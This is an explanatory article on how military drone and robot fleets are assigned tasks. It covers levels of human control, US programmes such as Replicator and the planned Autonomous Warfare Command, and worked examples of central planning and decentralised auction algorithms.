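# How military robotic fleets are assigned their tasks, and the risks of controlling many robots from one system

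## How a networked robotic fleet is commanded

A networked robotic fleet is a group of drones, boats or ground vehicles that share data and receive their tasks through common software. The machines can be of different types, and the fleet can be small. Armed forces want such fleets because a soldier who steers one drone can do little else, and few units can spare a soldier for every drone they could now afford. Software that assigns the tasks lets a few people direct many robots. However, if the software malfunctions or an unauthorized person gains control of it, it can misdirect all of them at once.

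"Swarm" is a narrower term with no agreed definition, as Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli acknowledge in *Robotic Swarms*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brief that draws on their 2020 study for the institute. Their working definition requires the robots to coordinate their actions with one another toward a common goal. The number of robots hardly matters, so two robots can form a swarm if each adjusts to what the other does, while a thousand drones that each fly their own route do not. Kelley Sayler applies much the same test in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, and thinks that deploying a swarm would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence, networking or both.

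A task is a piece of work that one robot can do, such as photographing a damaged bridge. Task allocation means deciding which robot does which task, and in what order. Command and control covers the people, rules, software and radio links through which commanders give orders and track the results.

### From a commander's goal to a robot's action

Suppose a commander has three robots and wants to know the condition of three damaged sites, A, B and C, before dark. Getting photographs of the sites requires several decisions, which different people or programs make.

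The commander decides the goal and sets limits on place and time. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the commander can give the robots a goal and let them work out the details, give them a specific plan, or choose a behaviour that engineers have already stored in them. Here the order might be to inspect all three sites, stay east of the river and finish by 18:00.

Software then splits the goal into tasks. "Inspect the sites" may become three tasks, one per site, or six if each site needs one pass from the air and another close up. The software can easily omit something at this step. If it drops site C from the list, no robot will break down or raise an alarm, and the fleet will finish early and report success.

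The next step is to allocate the sites among the robots. With one site for each robot, there are six possible allocations. If a robot may take two or all three sites, and the order of visits counts, there are sixty. Even this small mission therefore needs a rule for choosing, and someone must decide beforehand what makes one allocation better than another. A single program can choose for the whole fleet, or the robots can decide among themselves by exchanging messages. When allocation goes wrong, the usual sign is two robots over site A and none over B.

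Each robot now makes smaller decisions itself, such as which route to take, how to avoid obstacles, and when a low battery means turning back. It also reports on its task, so its designers must have decided beforehand what counts as "done". A robot that marks a site as inspected on arrival, without checking the picture, will report site B as done even if its camera recorded only smoke.

A person monitors this process and can intervene at any point to change the goal, delete a task, move site C from one robot to another, or halt a machine. One person can follow three robots individually. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that directly controlling individual robots in a large swarm would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so human control has to apply increasingly to the swarm as a whole. The person can then give only coarse instructions, such as "leave this area" or "everybody stop".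 Whether these instructions provide enough control depends on how much a robot may do before a person checks its actions.

### Approval, veto, or neither

Engineers and lawyers speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". With a human in the loop, the robot waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the robot acts unless a supervisor vetoes the action, so it proceeds if the supervisor doesn't respond. With a human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision.

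A robot that has reached site B may need to descend to ten metres for a clear picture. If the descent requires approval, the robot hovers until someone approves it. If a supervisor can only veto the descent, the robot announces it, waits perhaps twenty seconds, and goes down if nobody objects. With neither check, it descends and sends the picture afterwards. If the radio link fails for a minute, the robot awaiting approval keeps hovering and using up its battery. The robot subject to a veto descends without its supervisor having had a chance to object, and the robot with neither check acts as it would have anyway. A veto therefore depends on both a working link and an attentive supervisor.

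Under approval, a person judges every action. The main drawback is the time this takes. If each of the three robots sends four requests on its trip and each answer takes half a minute, the person spends six minutes answering. A hundred robots would send 400 requests, which would take more than three hours to answer. When approval breaks down, robots sit waiting, or the person approves requests faster than anyone could have looked at the pictures. When a veto breaks down, the stop order arrives after the robot has acted. A fleet that acts without approval or veto can keep working through jamming, but a mistake continues until the robot finishes or somebody notices the result.

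One fleet can use all three levels of human control. The robots might choose their routes freely, descend unless a human vetoes it, and enter a hospital's grounds only with human approval. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has to be asked about each action, because the question is too vague to be useful when asked about the whole fleet.

Official assurances of human control tend to leave unclear what kind of control is meant. ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms*, an Associated Press report from 2023, said that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. Both can be true, since a supervisor with a veto is in control in one sense. American policy bars the use of lethal autonomous systems without a senior official's approval,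 The Cipher Brief notes, but an official who approves a type of system has not approved any particular action it later takes. People also disagree about what such an approval should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself be treated as a weapon system. If that is correct, a review that examines only the drone misses the software that chooses its targets.

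### What armed forces have in late 2026

A good way to classify so-called drone swarms is by what happens when one robot drops out. Suppose three robots are sent to inspect separate sites, and the one assigned to site C breaks down on the way. If each robot has its own remote pilot, C stays uninspected until another pilot decides to send a robot there. In a pre-programmed display, such as a drone light show, each machine follows a path computed before take-off, so the other two continue on their paths and C stays uninspected. In a swarm, one of the remaining robots adds C to its own list of sites.

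Ukraine's use of large numbers of remote-controlled drones is by far the best documented. It sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a single year, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, and those units operate them one at a time. In one exception, which the Wall Street Journal described in September 2025, three Ukrainian drones coordinated with each other to decide when to strike a Russian position. That fleet was no bigger than the one in the survey mission.

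Most reports of swarms in combat give much less detail. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) mentions drone swarms in the Middle East and in the Russia-Ukraine war but does not describe any coordination between the drones. A massed attack looks the same from the ground whether or not the drones are coordinating.

Demonstrations have a longer record. According to Defense One, the US Navy's SWARM trials put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, while its LOCUST trials used choreographed ones, which makes LOCUST more like the light show. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli listed American, European, Turkish and Chinese projects around 2020 and found none that its makers claimed was operational. The Chinese project was a group of 56 boats, listed under perimeter surveillance. The list is now six years old, so it cannot be used to establish what China fields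 today. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in June 2026 that America's adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year, but production figures are also of little help in establishing what is fielded.

American delivery and purchase totals don't show how many machines can take a task from shared software, or take over the task of one that fails. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year. Over 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The rest were more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 surface and underwater vessels. A separate purchasing programme had ordered 30,000 cheap attack drones by the summer and planned to order 60,000 more in September, with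 a goal of over 200,000 by 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The American effort to buy such machines in bulk began on 28 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator initiative. According to the Department of War (the Department of Defense's second name since September 2025), it aimed to field "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Spreading American strength over many inexpensive machines would make it harder to hit, and an enemy might have to spend a costly missile on each one.

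The U.S. Defense Department picked seven companies to work on autonomy and on command and control for its Replicator programme. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) described a second batch of purchases that included software to make other Replicator systems more autonomous and resilient. Congress's researchers list a request to shift $300 million into the programme from the 2023 budget, $200 million that Congress provided for 2024, and a request for $500 million for 2025.

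By the summer of 2025 the department had fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to one former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, maintain that the core of the initiative survives under other labels. Hicks founded the initiative and Sherman was her speechwriter, so they have a stake in that conclusion, although later budgets support it as far as funding is concerned. They say less about whether the machines could work together. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying the Wall Street Journal, described field exercises in which software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles, and one in which an unmanned boat lost control after its rudder malfunctioned. Those details came from unnamed sources, but they fit the Pentagon's next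 step, an offer of up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a plain-language order into tasks for a mixed fleet.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, took over the work in 2025 under US Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver. Defense One calls the change essentially a rebranding. However, the department requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That is about 240 times as much, though Congress can cut the request.

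Hegseth then put a new office above the group. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, he gave one official authority over most smaller drones, over unmanned boats and ground vehicles with some exceptions, and over swarming software. This portfolio manager's office buys and tests systems and sets the technical standards by which machines from different makers exchange orders and data. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The manager's power to direct other organisations' staff does not extend to the use of military forces in operations, which commanders elsewhere direct.

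On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, due by 1 October 2027, and set up Project Agincourt to prepare it. The project is led by Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with commercial technology firms, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is to form its own component command. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan, summarising the founding memorandum, writes that the new command will support the existing regional commands, which suggests that they would still direct operations in their own areas. In an October letter West and Strasiser promised that no new system would be called ready until combatant commanders could use it in combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details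 New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

The Pentagon has approved the mission of a four-star headquarters for robots, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the forces and industry together to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes this mission from a memorandum of 30 November. The mission's wording does not require one program to assign every robot's tasks. Common standards and software would make such a program easier to build, but whether to build one is still undecided.

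The command does not yet exist. West and Strasiser aim to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial operating capability by the October deadline. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with more limited purchasing powers. Prospects in the House looked weaker by early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cited signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. West and Strasiser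 wrote that if no law is passed, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

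## Defining the tasks and assigning them from one central planner

A central planner is one program that gathers the fleet's data and assigns every task. Robots can also divide the work by auction, and a fleet that relies on one planner needs a way to cope with losing it. Much the same things make an allocation good or bad under either method, and they are easiest to see when one program makes all the choices.

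### What someone has to write down

The planner can use only information that people enter or sensors supply. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) sorts this information into the state of the robots, the tasks and the surroundings. A robot's state includes its position, skills, remaining energy and current work. A task may require a particular skill or a second robot, or may have to be done within a time window or at a certain point in a sequence. Information about the surroundings includes the time or energy needed for travel and anything that interferes with radio.

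For the survey mission in the previous section, the planner therefore needs data on which robots carry a camera, how long each battery lasts, and the 18:00 deadline. Someone must also enter the order to stay east of the river as a limit on routes. If the commander gave that order aloud and nobody entered it, the planner will calculate travel times across the river and treat them as valid.

Such limits can leave very little choice. Aziz and colleagues describe two robots with three jobs that together need six units of pushing and four of pulling. One robot can only push and has four units of effort available, while the other can push or pull and has six. The second robot must do all the pulling, which leaves it two units for pushing, so the first must supply the other four. The mission is therefore feasible only if both robots use all their effort.

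The planner must also compare robots. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines a robot's utility for a task as the expected quality of the result minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot can't do the task or the cost exceeds the quality. A robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 therefore ranks equal to one with quality 15 at cost 5. A commander who needs a sharp photograph may well prefer the first robot, but the planner will favor it only if someone has given quality more weight.

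Real systems put all this into structured messages. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *OpenUxAS*, open-source software for teams of unmanned vehicles, an order to photograph a road or coastline contains the line to follow and the camera angle. One of about thirty software services then computes the waypoints, and another validates mission requests. Each type of message has a published definition with its fields, units and default values. A field left blank can still affect the plan through its default value, so a reviewer should ask what the defaults are.

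Some engineers write the mission order in a formal language, whose rules are strict enough for a computer to prove whether a plan satisfies the order. In *Specification and Planning of UAV Missions*, Karaman, Rasmussen and colleagues use a language whose structure lets a search program find a workable plan quickly, then improve it if time allows. Such a proof checks the plan only against the written order, so it can't reveal that the commander forgot to include a site.

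Every entry is either a limit that no plan may break or a preference that the planner can trade against others. "Finish by 18:00" could be either. If it is a limit and no plan meets it, the planner should report that the mission is impossible. If it is a preference, the planner may return a plan that ends at 18:20. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues mention a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that recommended plans even when none could satisfy every limit, and left a person to choose the best one and repair it. That seems reasonable when people have time to read the plan, but when a fleet is waiting to launch, it is safe only if the screen shows which limit the plan breaks.

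### Which allocations a computer can solve exactly

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether a robot can handle one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or a team, and whether the planner assigns only the work at hand or builds a schedule of future work for each robot. The survey mission, with one site per robot and no later tasks, is the simplest case in all three respects.

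Their scheme assumes that tasks are independent, which often isn't true. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah et al., 2013) adds dependencies between tasks. In the mildest form, a robot's cost for one task depends on the other tasks in its own schedule. For example, a robot that has just visited one site may already be close to the next. The cost can also depend on other robots' schedules, as when a ground robot can't reach a site until another has cleared the road. In the hardest form, a task can be split in several ways, and the choice of split changes which robots' schedules depend on each other.

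These distinctions determine whether a computer can find the best plan in a reasonable time. One-to-one assignment can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With equal numbers of robots and sites, the work of the standard method grows with the cube of that number, so doubling both multiplies the work by about eight. Gerkey and Matarić ran this method on a 700 MHz Pentium III, already an old processor in 2004, and solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond and problems with 300 of each in under a second.

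An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Small cases may still be easy, but the time needed to guarantee the best answer can increase very rapidly as the case grows.

A problem can have many possible plans without being NP-hard. Ten robots and ten sites allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one allocations, and the standard method finds the best one without listing them. Scheduling is harder because each robot may take several sites in any order. With three robots, the survey mission's sixty plans become about 240 million with ten sites and about 178 trillion with fifteen. Gerkey and Matarić show that building such schedules is NP-hard in general, whether the goal is to minimize the weighted total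 cost or to have the busiest robot finish as early as possible. If travel time depends on the order of visits, the problem becomes a version of the travelling salesperson problem with several salespeople, which is also NP-hard.

Assigning tasks that need teams is also NP-hard, even without schedules, because the value of a team is not the sum of its members' values. For example, two robots without cameras are useless at a site that needs a photograph, whatever their other abilities. Assigning robots that can do several tasks at once is mathematically the same problem with robots and tasks swapped. Such robots are less common, because most mobile robots must be at a task's location to do it and can only be in one place at a time.

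A commander can therefore move a mission into a harder class with one short order. Three robots can easily be assigned to inspect three sites, but if the order is to inspect thirty, the planner may have to use a plan that is not provably the best.

### Three robots, three sites

The robots R1, R2 and R3 are about to inspect the three damaged sites, here labelled S1, S2 and S3. Each will visit one site. The planner has these travel times in minutes:

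| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| R2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| R3 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Let cᵢⱼ be the minutes that robot i needs to reach site j. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if the planner sends robot i to site j, and 0 if it does not. MinSum, the goal of least total travel, is then

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every site j, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every robot i.

The conditions are that each site gets exactly one robot and each robot gets exactly one site. MinMax keeps both conditions but minimises the longest trip, which is the largest cᵢⱼ among the chosen pairs. Assigning weapons to targets has a similar mathematical form.

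With only six possible allocations, it is easy to list them all:

| R1 | R2 | R3 | Total minutes | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S2 | S3 | 23 | 10 |
| S1 | S3 | S2 | 23 | 12 |
| S2 | S1 | S3 | 20 | 10 |
| S2 | S3 | S1 | 25 | 12 |
| S3 | S1 | S2 | 21 | 9 |
| S3 | S2 | S1 | 26 | 9 |

Assigning the pair with the shortest trip first, which is the obvious method, gives a total three minutes above the minimum. R1 goes to S1, since 4 minutes is the shortest time in the table. The shortest remaining trip is R3 to S2, at 7 minutes, which leaves R2 with S3, at 12. The total is 23 minutes, and the longest trip is as long as it can be.

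Engineers call this a greedy method, and many fleets have used it because it is quick and simple. Gerkey and Matarić found it, or a close variant, in most of the research systems they analysed. In one-to-one assignment it always achieves at least half the best possible utility, and they report anecdotal evidence that it usually does far better. However, that guarantee does not apply when the goal is to minimise total time. If R2 needed 100 minutes to reach S3 instead of 12, the greedy method would still send it there, for a total of 111 minutes, while the best possible total would remain 20.

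The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the MinSum plan. It works by subtracting numbers from the table until a complete allocation made up only of zeros appears. Each robot's entry below gives its numbers for S1, S2 and S3 in that order:

| Step | R1 | R2 | R3 | Subtracted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 5, 9 | 5, 9, 12 | 8, 7, 10 | 0 |
| Subtract each robot's smallest number | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 4, 7 | 1, 0, 3 | 16 |
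| Subtract each site's smallest number | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 4, 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 19 |
| Adjust where zeros clash | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 20 |

After the second subtraction, R1 and R2 each have their only zero at S1. Two lines, one through the column for S1 and one through the row for R3, cover every zero in the table. A complete allocation needs three zeros in different rows and columns, and two lines can't cover three such zeros, so the table doesn't yet contain a complete allocation. The smallest number outside the lines is the 1 for R1 at S2. The method subtracts 1 from every number outside the lines and adds 1 to the entry for R3 at S1, where the lines cross.

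Now a complete set of zeros exists. R2's only zero is at S1, so R2 takes S1, R1 must take S2, and R3 takes S3. In the original table, these assignments total 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 minutes.

The subtractions also prove that no other plan has a lower total. Every complete allocation uses one number from each row and one from each column, so subtracting from a whole row or column lowers all six totals equally. The last adjustment subtracts 1 from the rows for R1 and R2 and adds 1 to the column for S1, which lowers every total by 1. Altogether, the method has taken 20 minutes off every total and left no negative numbers, so every total must have been at least 20 minutes. Someone who distrusts the software can check this by hand.

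For MinMax, the planner can set a limit on trip length and check whether every task can still be assigned. With a limit of 8 minutes this is impossible, because no robot can reach S3 in that time. With a limit of 9 minutes, R1 can take S3, and R2 and R3 can take S1 and S2 in either arrangement. Both arrangements have a longest trip of 9 minutes, but sending R2 to S1 and R3 to S2 gives the shorter total travel time, 21 minutes. Testing each limit also takes polynomial time, so the planner can solve MinMax exactly and efficiently when each robot gets one task.

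### The goal is a command decision

Which plan is better depends on the mission. MinSum uses one minute less flying, which matters if batteries are short, while MinMax gets the last robot on site a minute earlier, which matters if the commander can't act until all the pictures are in. But under MinMax, the robot sent to S2 arrives after 7 minutes instead of 5. If S2 is a clinic with people trapped inside, those two minutes may matter more to the commander than anything else in the table.

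The preference can also be expressed as a weight. Gerkey and Matarić multiply each task's utility by its priority. If the planner counts each minute to S3 twice, the MinSum and MinMax plans tie at 30 weighted minutes. At any weight above 2, the planner sends R1 to S3. A deadline of nine minutes at S3 has the same effect, since only R1 can meet it. So a commander, a planning officer and a software engineer could each cause the same change of plan, and the engineer might do so months earlier, without knowing about the mission.

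For this reason, the order should state the goal, along with the sites and the deadline, in words that a commander can approve. "Use the fleet efficiently" is too vague, because the MinSum and MinMax plans both fit that description. A planning officer can show the commander both plans, since computing the second one takes no noticeable extra time for a fleet of this size. If the plans differ, someone with authority should choose between them.

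Giving operators control over the goal during a mission has had mixed results. Clare and colleagues put thirty people in charge of four simulated vehicles whose planner weighed up to five aims, such as covering new ground or saving fuel. One group worked with a fixed goal, another could select one aim at a time, and the third could combine aims freely. The vehicles bid for tasks among themselves, but the goal applied to all of them. Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could combine aims rated their own performance and confidence highest, and they answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups. Combining aims mostly helped operators understand the mission, which is useful if they must notice when a plan is wrong.

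### Larger missions and integer programming

When robots need schedules or teams, planners usually use integer programming. The engineer describes the mission with yes-or-no variables, like xᵢⱼ above, a quantity to minimise and a set of constraints. Mixed-integer programming adds variables that can take any value, such as start times, so the engineer can require that the second picture be taken within five minutes of the first. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best answer.

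Solvers use a technique called branch and bound to avoid checking every plan. In the small table, a solver can start with the two plans that send R1 to S2. They total 20 and 25 minutes, so 20 is the best so far. Sending R1 to S3 takes 9 minutes, and the other robots need at least 5 and 7 minutes to reach whichever remaining site is closer to each. Both plans that start this way must therefore total at least 21 minutes, and the solver can discard them without completing them. Sending R1 to S1 takes 4 minutes, and the others then need at least 9 and 7, so these plans total at least 20 and cannot beat the best one found. The solver has proved that 20 minutes is the minimum after working out two of the six plans.

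The US military has studied the approach for real tasks. Bays and Wettergren (2016), in *Optimized Waterspace Management and Scheduling Using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, applied it to a mine survey by unmanned vehicles, with the aim of finishing as early as possible. Kingston and Schumacher, in *Time-Dependent Cooperative Assignment*, used it for tasks in which several vehicles must do separate parts at or near the same moment, and each vehicle is available only at certain times. They calculated availability and cost separately from the assignment, which also lets a reviewer check the travel times without understanding the solver.

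However, computing the exact answer can take too long. The thesis *Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments* found full optimisation too slow for drones in flight, even when the problem was simplified by choosing the order of waypoints before designing the paths. Its alternative was receding-horizon planning, which covers only a limited stretch ahead and is repeated as the mission proceeds. This gave results close to the best possible, fast enough to use.

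*On the Concerted Design and Scheduling of Multiple Resources* measures the trade-off between planning speed and plan quality for drones that must keep a service running and return to stations to recharge or refuel. A receding-horizon method ran about 25,000 times faster than a commercial solver, but its plans were about 5.5% worse on average. A custom branch-and-bound program ran about 500 times faster with no loss in plan quality. These are averages over the cases tested, so a single plan could be worse. Still, a 5.5% loss is worth accepting if the situation would change before a perfect plan was ready.

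### Old data and constant reassignment

Gerkey and Matarić define "optimal" narrowly, as the best allocation given the information in the system, including any errors in it. If R2's position report is old, or the wind has risen since someone calculated the times, R2 may need 14 minutes to reach S1 instead of 5. The times in the MinSum plan then add up to 5 + 14 + 10 = 29 minutes. A planner with the correct number would send R1 to S1, R2 to S2 and R3 to S3, for a total of 23 minutes.

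The greedy plan also takes 23 minutes and doesn't use the wrong number. On this data, the provably best plan does worse than the greedy one. That is partly bad luck, but it also happens because a planner that searches for the lowest total tends to pick low figures, and some of those are low by mistake.

A planner can report how far its time estimates can be off before another plan becomes better. The MinSum plan totals 15 minutes plus the time R2 needs to reach S1, and the best plan that doesn't send R2 there totals 23. No other plan is better as long as R2 reaches S1 within 8 minutes, so the planner can underestimate R2's time by three minutes without affecting the choice, but not by four. Showing a supervisor this margin and the age of each position report would be more informative than showing the word "optimal".

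A central planner must collect the travel time from each robot to each site. Three robots and three sites require nine travel times, and a hundred of each require ten thousand. Gerkey and Matarić judged that a central planner using broadcast data is probably the better choice for fleets of fewer than about 200 robots, because it computes faster even though it needs more messages. In counting messages, they assume that every broadcast arrives. Jamming will block many of them, and the planner must then wait or use old values.

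A central planner usually replans when its data is out of date. Replanning also lets it reconsider which robots should take new sites if any appear after launch. If the robots can't change their assignments, giving each new task to the best free robot can achieve only a third of the utility that would have been possible had all the tasks been known in advance. Gerkey and Matarić note that no method can guarantee more without a forecast of future tasks.

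But replanning can leave robots repeatedly exchanging tasks and making little progress on any of them. Suppose the estimate for R1's trip to S3 alternates between 9 and 7 minutes as wind readings come in. When the estimate is 9, the MinSum plan sends R1 to S2 and R3 to S3. When it drops to 7, swapping the two sites lowers the total from 20 to 19, so the planner does so, then reverses the swap when the estimate returns to 9. If it replans every few seconds, both robots use up their batteries turning around. Checking individual plans won't reveal the fault, because each plan is the best one given the estimate at the time. The fault shows up in a count of how often each robot's task changed, or in a map of tracks that double back.

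One remedy is to change the plan only when the new one is better by a set minimum. The system that Clare and colleagues tested alerted its operator to a new plan only if it was at least 5% better than the current one. That threshold would be slightly too low here, because 19 is exactly 5% below 20 and the change would still qualify. A threshold of 10% would stop the flicker and still allow the correction for R2's late arrival, which saves about a fifth. With a much higher threshold, though, the fleet will keep bad plans.

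Robot football teams had the same problem, since their players could reconsider their roles about ten times a second. One team allowed an exchange only if both robots gained from it. In the survey mission, that rule would stop the swapping because R1 is better off with S2. But if the 7-minute estimate is correct, the rule would also block a better plan, which would reduce the total to 19 and the longest trip from 10 minutes to 7.

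### Goals that produce an unwanted plan

A planner with current data and no computing errors can still produce a plan that nobody wants. If it only minimized travel time, it would leave all three robots on the ground, for a total of zero. Only the requirement that every site get a robot prevents this. Designers often relax that requirement, because a fleet sometimes can't reach every site, and add a penalty for each site missed. With a penalty of 8 minutes, the plan with the lowest total sends R1 to S2 and R2 to S1 and skips S3, for 10 minutes of travel plus the penalty, or 18 minutes. The planner includes S3 only when the penalty exceeds 10 minutes. Whoever set the penalty at 8 probably didn't intend to leave S3 uninspected. A display of unassigned tasks, like the one in Clare and colleagues' system, at least makes the omission visible.

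Other goals fail because they are too narrow. When an operator in that experiment gave priority to covering new ground, the vehicles ignored searches the operator had ordered and stopped actively following targets they had already found. The designers had defined the goal that way to free vehicles for exploring. It worked in that people who could select only one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes, when their orders put exploration first. But the single-goal group changed goals an average of 28 times in a twenty-minute mission, against 12 for people who could combine goals. Three people in the single-goal group also later destroyed a simulated target when the mission's rules forbade it, while nobody in the other two groups did. With about ten people in each group, three violations are only weak evidence of a problem, and Clare and colleagues couldn't tell whether inexperience,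 training or the design was to blame.

A goal can also leave out something that affects every robot. Gerkey and Matarić warn that such omissions can have "detrimental, if not catastrophic" effects. Their example is congestion, where robots that share a road slow each other down. If R2 and R3 are ground vehicles and must cross the same narrow bridge, the travel times in the table may be right only for a robot travelling alone. The planner will keep sending both over the bridge, even if it gets more accurate travel times for single robots.

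Letting a person adjust more of the planner's settings may not improve the plans. Clare's team describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six participants planned drone missions under instructions to gain the most value in the least time. By those two measures, the best plans came from the version in which participants could not change the planner's weights. But the participants had been adding concerns of their own, such as risk, so the scores alone can't show whether their plans were really worse. That depends on whether the instructions or the participants had the better idea of the mission.

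Operators who can't express such concerns to the planner sometimes work around it. One of Clare's participants complained that the planner hid too much of its decision-making, and added, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." In that system, operators who disliked a route could create new search tasks to force a different allocation. This sends the robots where the operator wants them, but it also gives the planner tasks that nobody needs done, and the planner will give them the same weight as real tasks in the next plan.

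## Letting the robots divide the tasks among themselves

A fleet can also divide up tasks without a central planner. In decentralised allocation, each robot scores the tasks, exchanges messages with the others and works out its own share. No single machine has to collect all the data, so the fleet can still assign tasks if one machine is lost. But if the robots hold different data, their decisions may conflict.

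### From contracts to auctions

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers on a network could hand out work by inviting bids. Reid Smith worked at a Canadian defence research establishment, and his example was a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. A computer with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and announces the task to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information each bid should include, and a deadline. Eligible computers send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder, which becomes the contractor. In Smith's example, a sensor station offers three sensors and the manager chooses two of them.

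In this scheme, a computer can manage one task while it carries out another, so none has a permanent rank. A contractor can also split its task and invite bids for the parts. In the survey mission, R3 could reach S2, find that the building needs a closer look from the ground, and award that job to a ground robot without contacting headquarters.

Each manager is still a central planner for its own task. If R3 fails after making the award, no other robot is left to follow up on the job. Smith also assumed that a lower layer of software delivered messages reliably. He did not consider late bids a serious problem, because at worst the manager would choose a less suitable contractor. A lost award would do more damage, since R3 would record the job as assigned while the ground robot never started it.

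### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the manager in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In their single-task method, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), each robot's bid is a number it reports for how well it could do a task. Every robot keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for each site and the robot that made it. All the robots use the same rule to update their lists, so the lists end up the same if the messages get through.

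Suppose each robot's score for a site is 20 minus its travel time in minutes, using the times from the previous section:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| R2 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| R3 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

Each robot without a site considers the sites where its score beats the bid on its list and picks the one where it scores highest. It enters its bid and sends the list to the robots in range. A robot that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher bid for each site. A fixed rule settles ties, for example in favour of the lower-numbered robot. A robot that has been outbid gives up its site and bids again.

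| Round | R1 bids | R2 bids | R3 bids | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 for S1 | 15 for S1 | 13 for S2 | R1 keeps S1, R3 keeps S2, R2 has nothing |
| 2 | – | 8 for S3 | – | R2 takes S3 |

In the second round R2 can't bid for S2, because its score of 11 is below R3's 13. The scores add up to 16 + 13 + 8 = 37. The central planner's MinSum plan, which sends R1 to S2, R2 to S1 and R3 to S3, scores 15 + 15 + 10 = 40. R1 could make that plan possible by giving up one point and taking S2, but nothing in the auction prompts it to. The auction produces the same 23-minute plan as the greedy method. The rule also accepts every bid without checking it, so a robot that sends false bids can win any task it chooses, a danger covered in a later section.

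### What the 50 per cent guarantee covers

Like the greedy method, the auction always reaches at least half the best possible total score, as long as no score is negative and the messages arrive. R1's 16 for S1 is the highest score in the table. The best plan sends R1 to S2 and R2 to S1, and neither of those pairs can score more than 16, because the auction awards the highest-scoring pair first. Each award rules out at most two pairs in the best plan, one with the same robot and one with the same site, neither of which scores higher than the awarded pair. The best total is therefore at most twice the auction's.

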